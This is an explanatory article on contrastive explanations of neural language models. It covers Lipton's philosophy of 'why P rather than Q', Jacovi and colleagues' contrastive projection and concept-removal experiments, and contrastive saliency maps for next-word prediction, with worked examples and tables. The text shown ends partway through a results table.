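# Contrastive explanations of neural language models, from classifier labels to agent decisions

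## What is a contrastive explanation?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?". P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is an alternative that did not happen. In research on neural language models, the fact is usually an output, such as the label a model gave a text or the next word it produced, and the foil is another output it could have given. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) took the idea from philosophy and psychology, where it began as an account of how people explain events to one another.

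*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) introduces contrastive explanation with the example of a job applicant. A company hires X, and someone asks why. The full causal explanation includes X's degree, X's experience and the fact that X applied. If the question is why the company hired X rather than not hiring X, the answer leaves out the application, because X would have applied either way. If the question is why it hired X rather than Y, the answer may also leave out the degree, if Y has a similar one. Both questions are about the same decision, but their answers differ because each compares it with a different alternative, called the foil.

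Without a foil, there is too much to include in an explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, notes that every event has a long and dense causal history, most of which explains nothing in a given context. He imagines students who explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang. The problem is especially severe for neural networks, because every word of the input and many of the network's internal numbers contribute to each output. A complete answer to "why this label?" would have to include the whole computation.

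### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton stated the idea precisely in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He starts from the causal view that explaining an event means giving its causes, and adds what he calls the Difference Condition. Under this condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q".

In his standard example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had untreated syphilis too, it does not explain this difference, although it still caused Smith's paresis.

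The Difference Condition depends heavily on the word "corresponding", as a dispute with David Lewis shows. Lewis had proposed that an explanation should instead cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to be among good friends does not explain the choice, since he had good friends in both places. Lipton's *Making a Difference* supposes that Oxford invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation still passes Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he went to Monash instead. The Difference Condition correctly rules out this explanation, because the Oxford invitation corresponds to the Monash one and is now present.

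Lipton acknowledges that he has no general definition of a corresponding event, which would need to exclude irrelevant absences such as Cambridge's not inviting Lewis. He also acknowledges that real cases usually contain several differences, some of which work against each other, and that the condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual histories to compare. For example, a rise in temperature is a good explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer whose history lacks that rise.

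### One case or two

Two different questions about a language model can both sound contrastive. One is why the model labelled a review positive rather than negative. The other is why it labelled one review positive but another negative. The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguishes "rather than" questions, which compare the label a review got with a hypothetical label it did not get, from "but" questions, which compare two real reviews and the labels they got. Jacovi and colleagues, who restrict their own work to hypothetical alternatives, note that Miller reserves the word "foil" for the hypothetical alternative and calls the real one a "surrogate". Lipton uses "foil" for both.

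The Difference Condition fits Smith and Jones well because they are two real cases. A "rather than" question about a single review involves only one history, that of one text and one set of scores, so there is no second history to check for the missing event. Lipton suggests that the two kinds of question are connected, because Jones stands in for a Smith who stayed healthy. In his view, we would prefer to compare Smith with that healthy version of himself, but nobody can observe it, so we settle for a similar real person.

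The obstacle is much smaller with a neural model, because anyone who can run the model can change one word of the review, hold everything else constant, and read the new label. Lipton's other worry still applies, that a question running backward from a different outcome to a different past tends to have no definite answer. We can't say what would have been different beforehand if Johnson had not won the race. Similarly, an enormous number of altered reviews would be labeled negative. A method that answers by altering the input therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, usually to prefer the smallest change.

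### Labels, scores and boundaries

A few terms from machine learning make the idea of "evidence between two outputs" exact. A classifier is a model that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The deep part of the network, the encoder, turns the tokens into a vector, a list of numbers, and a final layer turns the vector into one raw score for each label. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that for a label *i* with logit *z*ᵢ

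*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

One task in Jacovi and colleagues' paper is predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. Their example, labelled "dentist", is a man with 25 years of experience, an affiliation with a medical centre, and specialties that include oral and maxillofacial surgery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits are 3 for dentist, 2 for surgeon and −1 for accountant. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. Dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax denominator, so the odds between any two labels depend only on the difference between their logits. For dentist against surgeon, the odds are exp(3 − 2), or about 2.7 to 1.

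Suppose that the mention of a medical centre had added 2 points each to dentist and surgeon, and nothing to accountant. Without it, the logits for dentist, surgeon and accountant would be 1, 0 and −1. The odds of dentist against surgeon would still be 2.7 to 1, but the odds of dentist against accountant would fall from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The mention is therefore strong evidence for dentist over accountant but no evidence for dentist over surgeon, which is the same pattern as in the example of the applicant's degree.

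The decision boundary between two leading labels is the set of inputs at which their logits are equal, and a text changed enough to cross it gets the other label. A gradient measures how fast a chosen score would rise or fall if one of the numbers representing the input changed slightly, so it gives an estimate of which tokens matter that takes little compute. The gold label is the correct answer according to human annotators or the task definition. The fact in a contrastive question is normally the model's prediction, whether or not it matches the gold label, so errors can be explained as well as correct predictions.

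A language model that writes text works like a classifier with many labels, one for each token in its vocabulary. It computes a logit for each token, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A language-model agent puts such a model inside a larger loop. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. For an agent, the foil can be a different final outcome, separated from the original request by many steps of reasoning and action.

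### Contrastive and counterfactual

A contrastive explanation identifies the evidence that favours one output over another. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input for which the model would have produced a different output. An explanation can be one without being the other. Suppose a model labels a biography "dentist". Highlighting the words that favour "dentist" over "accountant" gives a contrastive explanation but no changed input. Replacing the whole text with an accountant's biography would presumably change the label to "accountant", but it would not show which words in the original had mattered.

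A minimal edit to an input can provide both a counterfactual and a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use a textbook classifier that predicts whether a user reads or skips an item. It has four features: the author is known or unknown, the thread is new or a follow-up, the text is long or short, and the user is at home or at work. The classifier predicts that the user skips anything long, and reads anything short unless it is a follow-up by an unknown author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, which reaches the user at work, the prediction is "reads". If only the length changes, from short to long, the prediction becomes "skips". The altered item is a counterfactual explanation, and the feature that had to change, length, is the contrastive answer to "why reads rather than skips?".

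Ignatiev and colleagues formally define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough. A prediction can have more than one such set. Under the rules above, the prediction also flips if the thread becomes a follow-up and the author becomes unknown, though neither change works alone. The answer to a plain "why reads?" is instead a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining features are. Shortness plus a new thread is one such set. Ignatiev and colleagues call it the only one, but under their own rules shortness plus a known author also guarantees the prediction.

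They prove that the minimal guarantees and the minimal changes determine each other. Every minimal guarantee contains at least one feature from each minimal change, and no more features than that requires. The same is true with the two swapped. In the example, both guarantees include length, and each adds either the thread or the author. The result is exact, but it depends on a logical representation of the model. For a large language model and a paragraph of ordinary text, where every token has thousands of possible replacements, researchers mostly search for small edits and don't attempt a proof.

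When there are more than two labels, the edit must also change the prediction to the specific label the person asked about. Ignatiev and colleagues' basic definition only requires the prediction to change from the fact to any other label. Removing the dental vocabulary from the biography might change "dentist" to "surgeon", which doesn't help someone who asked why the prediction wasn't "accountant".

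Contrastive explanation is different from contrastive learning, a training method in which a model learns to give similar inputs similar vectors and dissimilar inputs different ones.

### Who chooses the foil

In an experiment on a classifier, the researcher chooses the foil, which may be the gold label when the model got the answer wrong, the label with the second-highest score, or every other label in turn. Outside the laboratory, the person asking for the explanation chooses the foil but seldom states it. Lipton borrows a case about a famine in India, which a peasant there blames on the drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to stock food reserves. They can both be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

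An explanation can therefore be true and still fail because the reader has a different foil in mind. Highlighted words that explain why a model chose "dentist" over "accountant" will look like a mistake to a reader who wondered why it didn't choose "surgeon". In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already made a similar point about faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation reflect what really produced the output. They observe that there are many ways to highlight words that support a prediction, and that a highlight can meet the accepted standard of faithfulness but mean nothing to the reader. They proposed highlights built around a contrast, to their knowledge the first in NLP. Experiments with people are needed to test whether stating the foil helps readers.

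When a why-question leaves its foil unstated, listeners have to infer it. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, is supposed to have answered "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with this example and tests three hypotheses about how listeners infer the foil. They might choose what they had expected to happen, what is most similar to what did happen, or what they think, knowing the outcome, could have happened instead.

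Besch and Gerstenberg wrote five short scenarios, each in three variations, and divided 200 people in the United States into four groups of about fifty. One group read a why-question about each scenario, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose among three readings of what the questioner meant. The other three groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead, without interpreting the question. Besch and Gerstenberg then checked which of these three groups' choices best matched the first group's readings.

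The hindsight judgments were clearly the best predictor of the chosen readings. Across the 45 options, their correlation with those readings was 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation, and they alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variance. A second analysis, on individual choices, compared each predictor with a baseline that gave the three options equal odds. Hindsight predicted choices much better than the baseline, closeness did better by a smaller margin, and prior expectation did worse. The outcome itself seems to change which alternatives come to mind. In one variation, Frank is the one who wants cooler air, and the air conditioning is the effective way to get it. Once people learn that Sally opened the window, they tend to take the question as asking why she did that rather than turn on the air conditioning. Part of the match may reflect how similar the two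 tasks are, since "what could have happened instead?" comes close to asking for a foil outright.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same materials to four language models and drew 50 one-letter answers from each model for every scenario and question. The table's agreement column counts the scenarios in which a model's most common reading matched the most common human one; random choice would average 5. The cross-entropy column measures how poorly a model's distribution of answers predicts the human distribution, so lower is better. Using one half of the human participants to predict the other half gave a score of 0.86.

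| Model | Agreement with people (of 15) | Variance in its foils explained by its own hindsight judgments | Cross-entropy with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% | 2.63 |

The larger models often chose the foil that most people chose, while the two small ones did little better than chance. All four had worse cross-entropy than a model that spread its answers evenly over the three options, which would score about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Llama scored worse than this even though it agreed with people in 12 scenarios, because it gave very little weight to readings that a fair number of people chose. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes a model for putting too much weight on one reading as well as for choosing the wrong foil.

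The more telling weakness is that a model's foils are only loosely connected to its own judgments of what could have happened instead. People's judgments predicted their foils well, but in the analysis of individual choices, none of the three predictors did better than equal odds for any of the four models.

These results come from fifteen short texts with ready-made options, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. The newest of the four models, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, so later models may well do better. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil themselves.

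## How can the evidence that separates two labels be found inside a classifier?

Once someone has stated a foil, we can look for what in the model favours the fact over it. For a classifier, subtracting one label's logit from the other's gives part of the answer. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues built a method on this subtraction and tried it on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained further on two classification tasks.

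### The contrastive direction

Let h be the encoder's vector for a text. The final layer holds one weight vector w for each label, and a label's logit is the dot product w·h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Subtracting the foil's logit from the fact's gives

w_fact·h − w_foil·h = (w_fact − w_foil)·h = u·h.

The vector u = w_fact − w_foil is the contrastive direction. The model gives the fact a higher logit than the foil exactly when u·h is positive. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it can't affect which is higher. In the choice between "dentist" and "surgeon", the mention of a medical centre was evidence of this kind.

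Jacovi and colleagues then project h onto u, which keeps the component of h that lies along u and discards the rest:

C(h) = ((u·h) / (u·u)) u.

The result has the same length as h, so it can go through the same final layer and produce a new set of logits.

To find out what a word or concept contributes, they remove it and compare the model's probabilities before (p) and after (q). Their measure is

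δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil).

Each fraction is the fact's share of the probability the model gives to the two labels together. If removing a word lowers that share from 0.9 to 0.6, δ is 0.3, and the word was evidence for the fact against that foil. A researcher can use δ to rank the words for one foil, or to compare how much a single word counts against different foils.

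### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three labels and uses vectors of two numbers. Let w_A = (2, 1), w_B = (2, −1) and w_C = (0, 3), and suppose the encoder turns some text into h = (3, 0.5). The fact is A and the foil is B, so u = (0, 2). Masking one word changes h to (3, −0.25).

| Vector given to the final layer | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | A's share of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
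| Original, (3, 0.5) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Original, projected, (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Word masked, (3, −0.25) | 5.75 | 6.25 | −0.75 | 0.38 |
| Word masked, projected, (0, −0.25) | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.38 |

The masked word was evidence for A over B, because A's share drops from 0.73 to 0.38 and δ is about 0.35. In the original text, the projection leaves A one point ahead of B, as before, but makes C the top label. C had been far behind because A and B both got 6 points from the first number in h, and the projection removed those points because they didn't help to separate A from B.

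The share is the same with and without the projection, and this is true of every example. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_fact), where z is the logit, gives

p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·h)),

which is the sigmoid function of u·h. Projecting h onto u doesn't change u·h, so it can't change the share either, before or after the intervention. The contrast in δ therefore comes entirely from restricting attention to two labels. Anyone could skip the projection, take the model's ordinary outputs, ignore the other labels and get the same δ. Jacovi and colleagues describe the projection as a step that comes before the measurement, but they also note that it preserves the contrast by construction, which is why they use another measure when they study the projection alone.

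### What the projection adds

That other measure covers all the labels. It is a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. In the worked example it is about 4.0, mostly because C's probability rises from less than 1 per cent to 67 per cent. If C is the foil instead of B, it is about 2.3.

A large divergence means that the model's decision depended heavily on evidence the two labels share. Jacovi and colleagues computed it for a RoBERTa model that predicts occupations from biographies. The average was 2.2 for "attorney" against "paralegal" and 0.5 for "attorney" against "DJ". Legal vocabulary presumably supports both attorney and paralegal, so once the projection removes it, the model favors them less over other occupations. Very little supports both attorney and DJ, so the projection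 keeps most of what made the model choose "attorney". The divergence shows how close two labels are in the final layer, but it doesn't identify which words in the text the model relied on.

### Masking words and removing concepts

Jacovi and colleagues intervene in one of two ways to connect the contrast with something in the text. The simpler way is to replace words with a mask token. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in masked words, so a text with a few masks resembles its training data.

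A concept such as a person's gender is harder to remove, because many words can carry it. Here they use amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model uses a piece of information that it contains. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the vectors of many texts labelled for it, and the classifier's weights mark a direction. The researcher deletes the component of every vector along that direction, which is called projecting onto the classifier's null space, and then trains a new classifier on what remains. The cycle repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out* that one round is seldom enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same concept.

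This is roughly the reverse of the contrastive projection, which keeps one direction and deletes all the others.

Elazar and colleagues' results on BERT, an earlier model of the same type as RoBERTa, show why removing information is a better test of whether a model uses it than predicting it from the model's vectors. A linear classifier given BERT's vectors could identify whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing. Yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged, at about 94 per cent. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut it to 62 per cent.

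Removing directions could also lower accuracy by damaging the vectors, so a control experiment removed an equal number of random directions. In the part-of-speech test, this left accuracy at 90 per cent, which suggests that most of the original drop came from losing the grammatical information.

### Which foil a shortcut works against

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models often find shortcuts in this task. "Entailment" is a good guess if every content word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and "contradiction" is a good guess if the hypothesis contains a word like "not". Researchers knew about both shortcuts before 2021. To find out which alternative label each shortcut counts against, Jacovi and colleagues measured δ on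 a RoBERTa model with 90 per cent accuracy on the MultiNLI dataset.

| Concept | Fact | δ against each foil |
|---|---|---|
| All content words overlap | Entailment | Neutral 0.433, contradiction 0.006 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment 0.195, neutral 0.051 |
| Hypothesis alone is enough | Entailment | Neutral −0.031, contradiction −0.005 |

Overlap is strong evidence for entailment over neutral, but almost none for entailment over contradiction. In line with this, the model labelled 64 per cent of pairs with full overlap as entailment, 29 per cent as contradiction and only 6 per cent as neutral. An explanation that only listed overlap as a reason for "entailment" would not show that overlap does little to rule out contradiction.

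The negation figures come from a different intervention, so their size isn't directly comparable with that of the overlap figures. Concept removal gave inconclusive results for negation, possibly because the final layer no longer contains it in a detectable form. Two members of the team instead rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand to include a negation without changing the meaning, for example turning "The street is crowded" into "The street is not empty". Some rewrites are looser, such as changing "touching each other" to the weaker "not far away from each other", so part of the 0.195 may reflect changes in meaning.

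The third concept covers pairs that a separate model got right without seeing the premise. Removing this concept had almost no effect on MultiNLI. On SNLI, an older dataset, δ was 0.505 against contradiction and 0.463 against neutral. The concept strongly supports entailment there, but about equally over both foils, so naming the foil adds little to the explanation.

### Gender in the biographies

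The occupation model chooses among 27 occupations and gets 87.5 per cent right. Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from its vectors and looked for the pairs of occupations whose balance changed most. The largest change was in "paralegal" against "attorney", with a δ of 0.804, followed by "professor" against "teacher", with 0.225. Since a share can't exceed 1, a δ of 0.804 means that the share of "paralegal" fell, on average, from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent.

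Only 9 per cent of the paralegals in the data are men, compared with 62 per cent of the attorneys. The sign of δ can't show which gender supports which occupation, because erasing gender doesn't make anyone male or female. Jacovi and colleagues instead used the angle between u and the direction for "male", and found that "male" supports "attorney".

Masking names and pronouns in the same biographies also had its largest effect on the same pair, but δ was only 0.105. The effect was 0.012 for "paralegal" against "accountant" and nearly zero for "paralegal" against "composer".

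The gap between 0.804 and 0.105 is hard to interpret. The rest of a biography may still reveal the person's gender after its names and pronouns are gone, in which case masking understates the effect. The null-space projection may also have removed other information that differs between paralegals and attorneys, in which case 0.804 overstates it. Jacovi and colleagues don't report a random-direction control, and that control would detect only general damage. The ranking of the pairs is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

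### When the foil changes the highlight

The same measure can pick out single words. For inputs the models had misclassified, Jacovi and colleagues treated the wrong label as the fact and the gold label as the foil, then masked each word and each pair of adjacent words in turn to rank them. They repeated the ranking without a named foil, which amounts to comparing the fact with all the other labels together.

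For one biography, the model predicted "physician" but the gold label was "surgeon". Without a foil, the highest-ranked phrase was "top medicine", which explains little about the mistake because surgeons study medicine too. With "surgeon" as the foil, the highest-ranked phrase was "patients died".

In the inference task, however, the ordinary highlight usually matched one of the contrastive ones, most often the one with the gold label as foil. An ordinary highlight may therefore already be contrastive, with an unstated foil. This is likely whenever one rival label has most of the remaining probability. In the worked example, B has nearly all the probability that A doesn't have, so comparing A with "everything else" is almost the same as comparing it with B. Jacovi and colleagues show the match in a few examples and don't report how often it occurs overall.

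They also tested the method on data where the right highlight was known. In one version they added "Indeed," to the start of every entailment hypothesis and "Though," to all the others, then trained a model on this data. That first word should be the top highlight when entailment is the fact or the foil, but not when the comparison is between contradiction and neutral. The ranking was correct in 98 per cent of cases, and in 96 to 97 per cent when another label had the special word. This is good evidence that the measure can find a difference between two labels, although an artificial word that reveals the label is much easier to find than most evidence in real text.

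### How clean is concept removal?

Later work casts doubt on the iterative null-space method that produced the gender result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments and compares that method with two newer ones. Mean projection averages the vectors for each value of a concept and deletes the directions between the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already tested it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

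The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each removal, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1 per cent before any removal.

| Information removed | Iterative method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

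In two of the three cases, the iterative method did less damage than deleting the same number of random directions, so its results don't show whether BERT uses the information. The main problem is that the method deletes too many directions. It deleted 779 to remove grammatical relations, whereas mean projection needed 41.

This problem probably affected the gender experiment less. Gender has only two values in the biographies, so each round deletes far less than it does for a concept with 41 values. In Elazar and colleagues' tests on two-valued concepts, the random control barely changed BERT's accuracy.

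Correlated information is a more serious problem for gender, and a precise method doesn't solve it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. This is the same two-output comparison as u·h. They wanted to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. After LEACE removed the stereotype, the same rise multiplied them by only 7.7.

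Their own method, SPLICE, also requires the vectors to keep their correlation with the factual score, and it kept the figure at 13.4. But it had a side effect too in the two Llama 2 models, where it raised the figure well above its original value, from 15.7 to 24.3 in the smaller one.

They prove that the choice between such methods makes no difference if someone retrains the final layer afterwards without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The choice usually does matter if the final layer stays unchanged, as it must when explaining a model, because retraining would produce a different model. So how much gender separates "paralegal" from "attorney" depends partly on the method used to remove gender.

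### Linear information and the last layer

Null-space projection only removes information that a linear classifier can find. Nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept, as Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. They instead learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors look the same for every value of the concept, whereas linear methods only need to match the averages. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods also left traces of gender in the biographies, and that removing gender thoroughly also removes some of the information needed to predict the occupation. Less of that information was lost with more capable models, whose vectors separate the two kinds of information more.

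This limit matters less for the contrastive measure because the final layer is linear and can use little of the information that only a nonlinear classifier can extract.

The restriction to the last layer matters more, because gender could change what the encoder's early layers pass on and no longer be detectable as gender by the end. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that if removing a concept has no effect, the final layer did not use it, but an earlier layer may have.

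Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models read résumés and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get an interview. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. To reduce this bias, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender by subtracting one group's average activations, the internal numbers at each layer, from the other's. They then moved the activations for every token at every layer along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. In the open models where they could do this, the differences fell to below 2.5 per cent, and usually below 1 per cent. The method also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college. Scores on MMLU, a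 general knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The result is also strong evidence that these directions affected the decisions, which a test on the last layer alone can't establish.

### Labels as words, and one foil at a time

In a model that answers in words, the labels are tokens such as "Yes" and "No", and the difference between their output weights serves as u. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) still uses this construction, applying it to the two most probable next tokens. But a direction that separates "Yes" from "No" may reflect those words as much as the judgment behind them.

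*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tests this with models that judge whether an answer is correct. It computes a direction from the average activations for Yes and No and adds it partway through the network. One unit of the direction shifted the logits towards "correct" by 2.4 points when the model replied "Yes" or "No", by 1.3 points when it replied "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and by 0.5 points when the letters were swapped. The direction evidently contains some of the judgment, since it still works with other labels, but much of its effect depends on the label words. When the direction was added close to the output, the effect with swapped letters reversed.

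*Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that, in small language models, concept directions built from output weights tend to lie where activations vary most, while directions for the same concepts measured in the activations tend to lie where activations vary little. A contrastive direction taken from the final layer is therefore a poor guide to where earlier layers represent the same distinction.

Jacovi and colleagues compare the fact with only one foil at a time. They suggest that future work could use several foils at once by projecting onto a larger space. Going through the foils one by one is still practical with 27 occupations, but a language model that predicts the next word has tens of thousands of them. For that task, Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses gradients, because erasing every input word for every foil can take too much computation.

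## Why did a language model predict one word and not another?

The language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A common explanation for such a prediction is a saliency map, which scores each input token by its influence on the output. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig found that ordinary maps often give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That score is reasonable, because "from" rules out nearly everything except verbs ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" fit after "from" just as well, so the map doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

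The next word has to fit its context in part of speech, number, tense and meaning. An ordinary saliency map combines the evidence about all of these into one score per input token. This is less of a problem for a classifier with three labels, which has fewer distinctions to make.

Recent words get high scores for a second reason when the model wrote them itself. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". The attribution map for "noir" concentrates on those three words and gives little weight to the user's prompt. The map reasonably explains why "noir" came next, but reading it as an account of how the prompt shaped the reply is a mistake, called the self-attribution fallacy in the paper. Naming a foil makes the question about the next token more precise, but the answer still doesn't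 explain the prompt's influence on the reply.

### Three contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig modified three existing saliency methods by replacing the fact's output with the difference between the fact's output and the foil's. In the table, xᵢ is the embedding of token *i* (the vector that represents it at the model's input), and x₋ᵢ is the input with token *i* set to zero. The symbol q is the model's output for a word, usually its logit, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ.

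| Method | Ordinary score of token *i* | Contrastive score of token *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢ q_fact‖₁ | ‖∇ᵢ (q_fact − q_foil)‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇ᵢ q_fact · xᵢ | ∇ᵢ (q_fact − q_foil) · xᵢ |
| Erasure | q_fact(x) − q_fact(x₋ᵢ) | [q_fact(x) − q_fact(x₋ᵢ)] − [q_foil(x) − q_foil(x₋ᵢ)] |

The gradient norm sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a token. Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, which gives a signed score. Erasure reruns the model without the token and measures the change in output directly, which requires one extra run per token.

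For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive map is exactly the fact's ordinary map minus the foil's, so anyone who has both ordinary maps can subtract them without a new method. This doesn't work for the gradient norm. Suppose a token's gradient is (3, 1) for the fact and (3, −1) for the foil. Both L1 norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0. But the gradient of the difference is (0, 2), which has a norm of 2 because the token does affect the choice between the words. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study because it has no sign and so can't show which word a token favours.

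It makes no difference to the contrastive scores whether q is a logit or a log-probability, because the softmax denominator cancels, as it does in the odds between two labels. With *z* for the logit,

log p_fact − log p_foil = z_fact − z_foil.

The ordinary scores do depend on the choice. With log-probabilities, the ordinary gradient works out as

∇ᵢ log p_fact = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ᵢ(z_fact − zⱼ),

which is an average of the contrastive gradients against every word in the vocabulary, weighted by each word's probability. So this map, like the ordinary highlights for classifiers, already has an unstated foil, which here is the whole vocabulary at once. Choosing a single foil picks one term out of this average.

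### "Barking" rather than "crying"

The logits in this table are invented, and show what happens when someone erases one word of the example.

| Input | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six words | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| "from" erased | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "dog" erased | 7 | 8 | −1 |

Erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, so "from" has an ordinary score of 5 for "barking" and a contrastive score of 0. Erasing "dog" lowers only the logit of "barking", by 3, so "dog" scores 3 on both measures. The ordinary map therefore ranks "from" above "dog", while the contrastive map attributes the choice entirely to "dog". The contrastive map better explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", because the odds favor "barking" by about 7.4 to 1 with or without "from", but favor "crying" by about 2.7 to 1 without "dog".

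Yin and Neubig's maps of the real GPT-2 show the same pattern. "Dog" supports "barking" when the foil is "crying", but "stop" is the word that matters when the foil is "walking", presumably because people ask for barking to stop more often than walking.

### A test on grammar

These maps look sensible, but they are hard to check because nobody knows independently which words GPT-2 relied on to choose "barking". Grammar makes checking easier, since a rule often identifies the one word that decides between two forms. BLiMP is a dataset of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one acceptable and the other not. It has 67 sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. Yin and Neubig used parsing software to mark the deciding word in each sentence of 12 paradigms from five grammatical phenomena, though their full results list only 11 paradigms.

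| Phenomenon | Sentence, with fact / foil | Marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Katherine can't help herself / himself. | Katherine |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture. | respected |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice. | this |
| Negative polarity items | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed. | Even |
| Subject–verb agreement | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear. | sketch |

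They made maps for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and compared them with the marked evidence in three ways. The dot product adds up the scores that a map gives to the evidence. "Probes needed" counts how far down the ranking of tokens the evidence first appears. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the evidence's position in the ranking, so it equals 1 if the evidence always comes first. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which random scores would average 0.58 on for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo.

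| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
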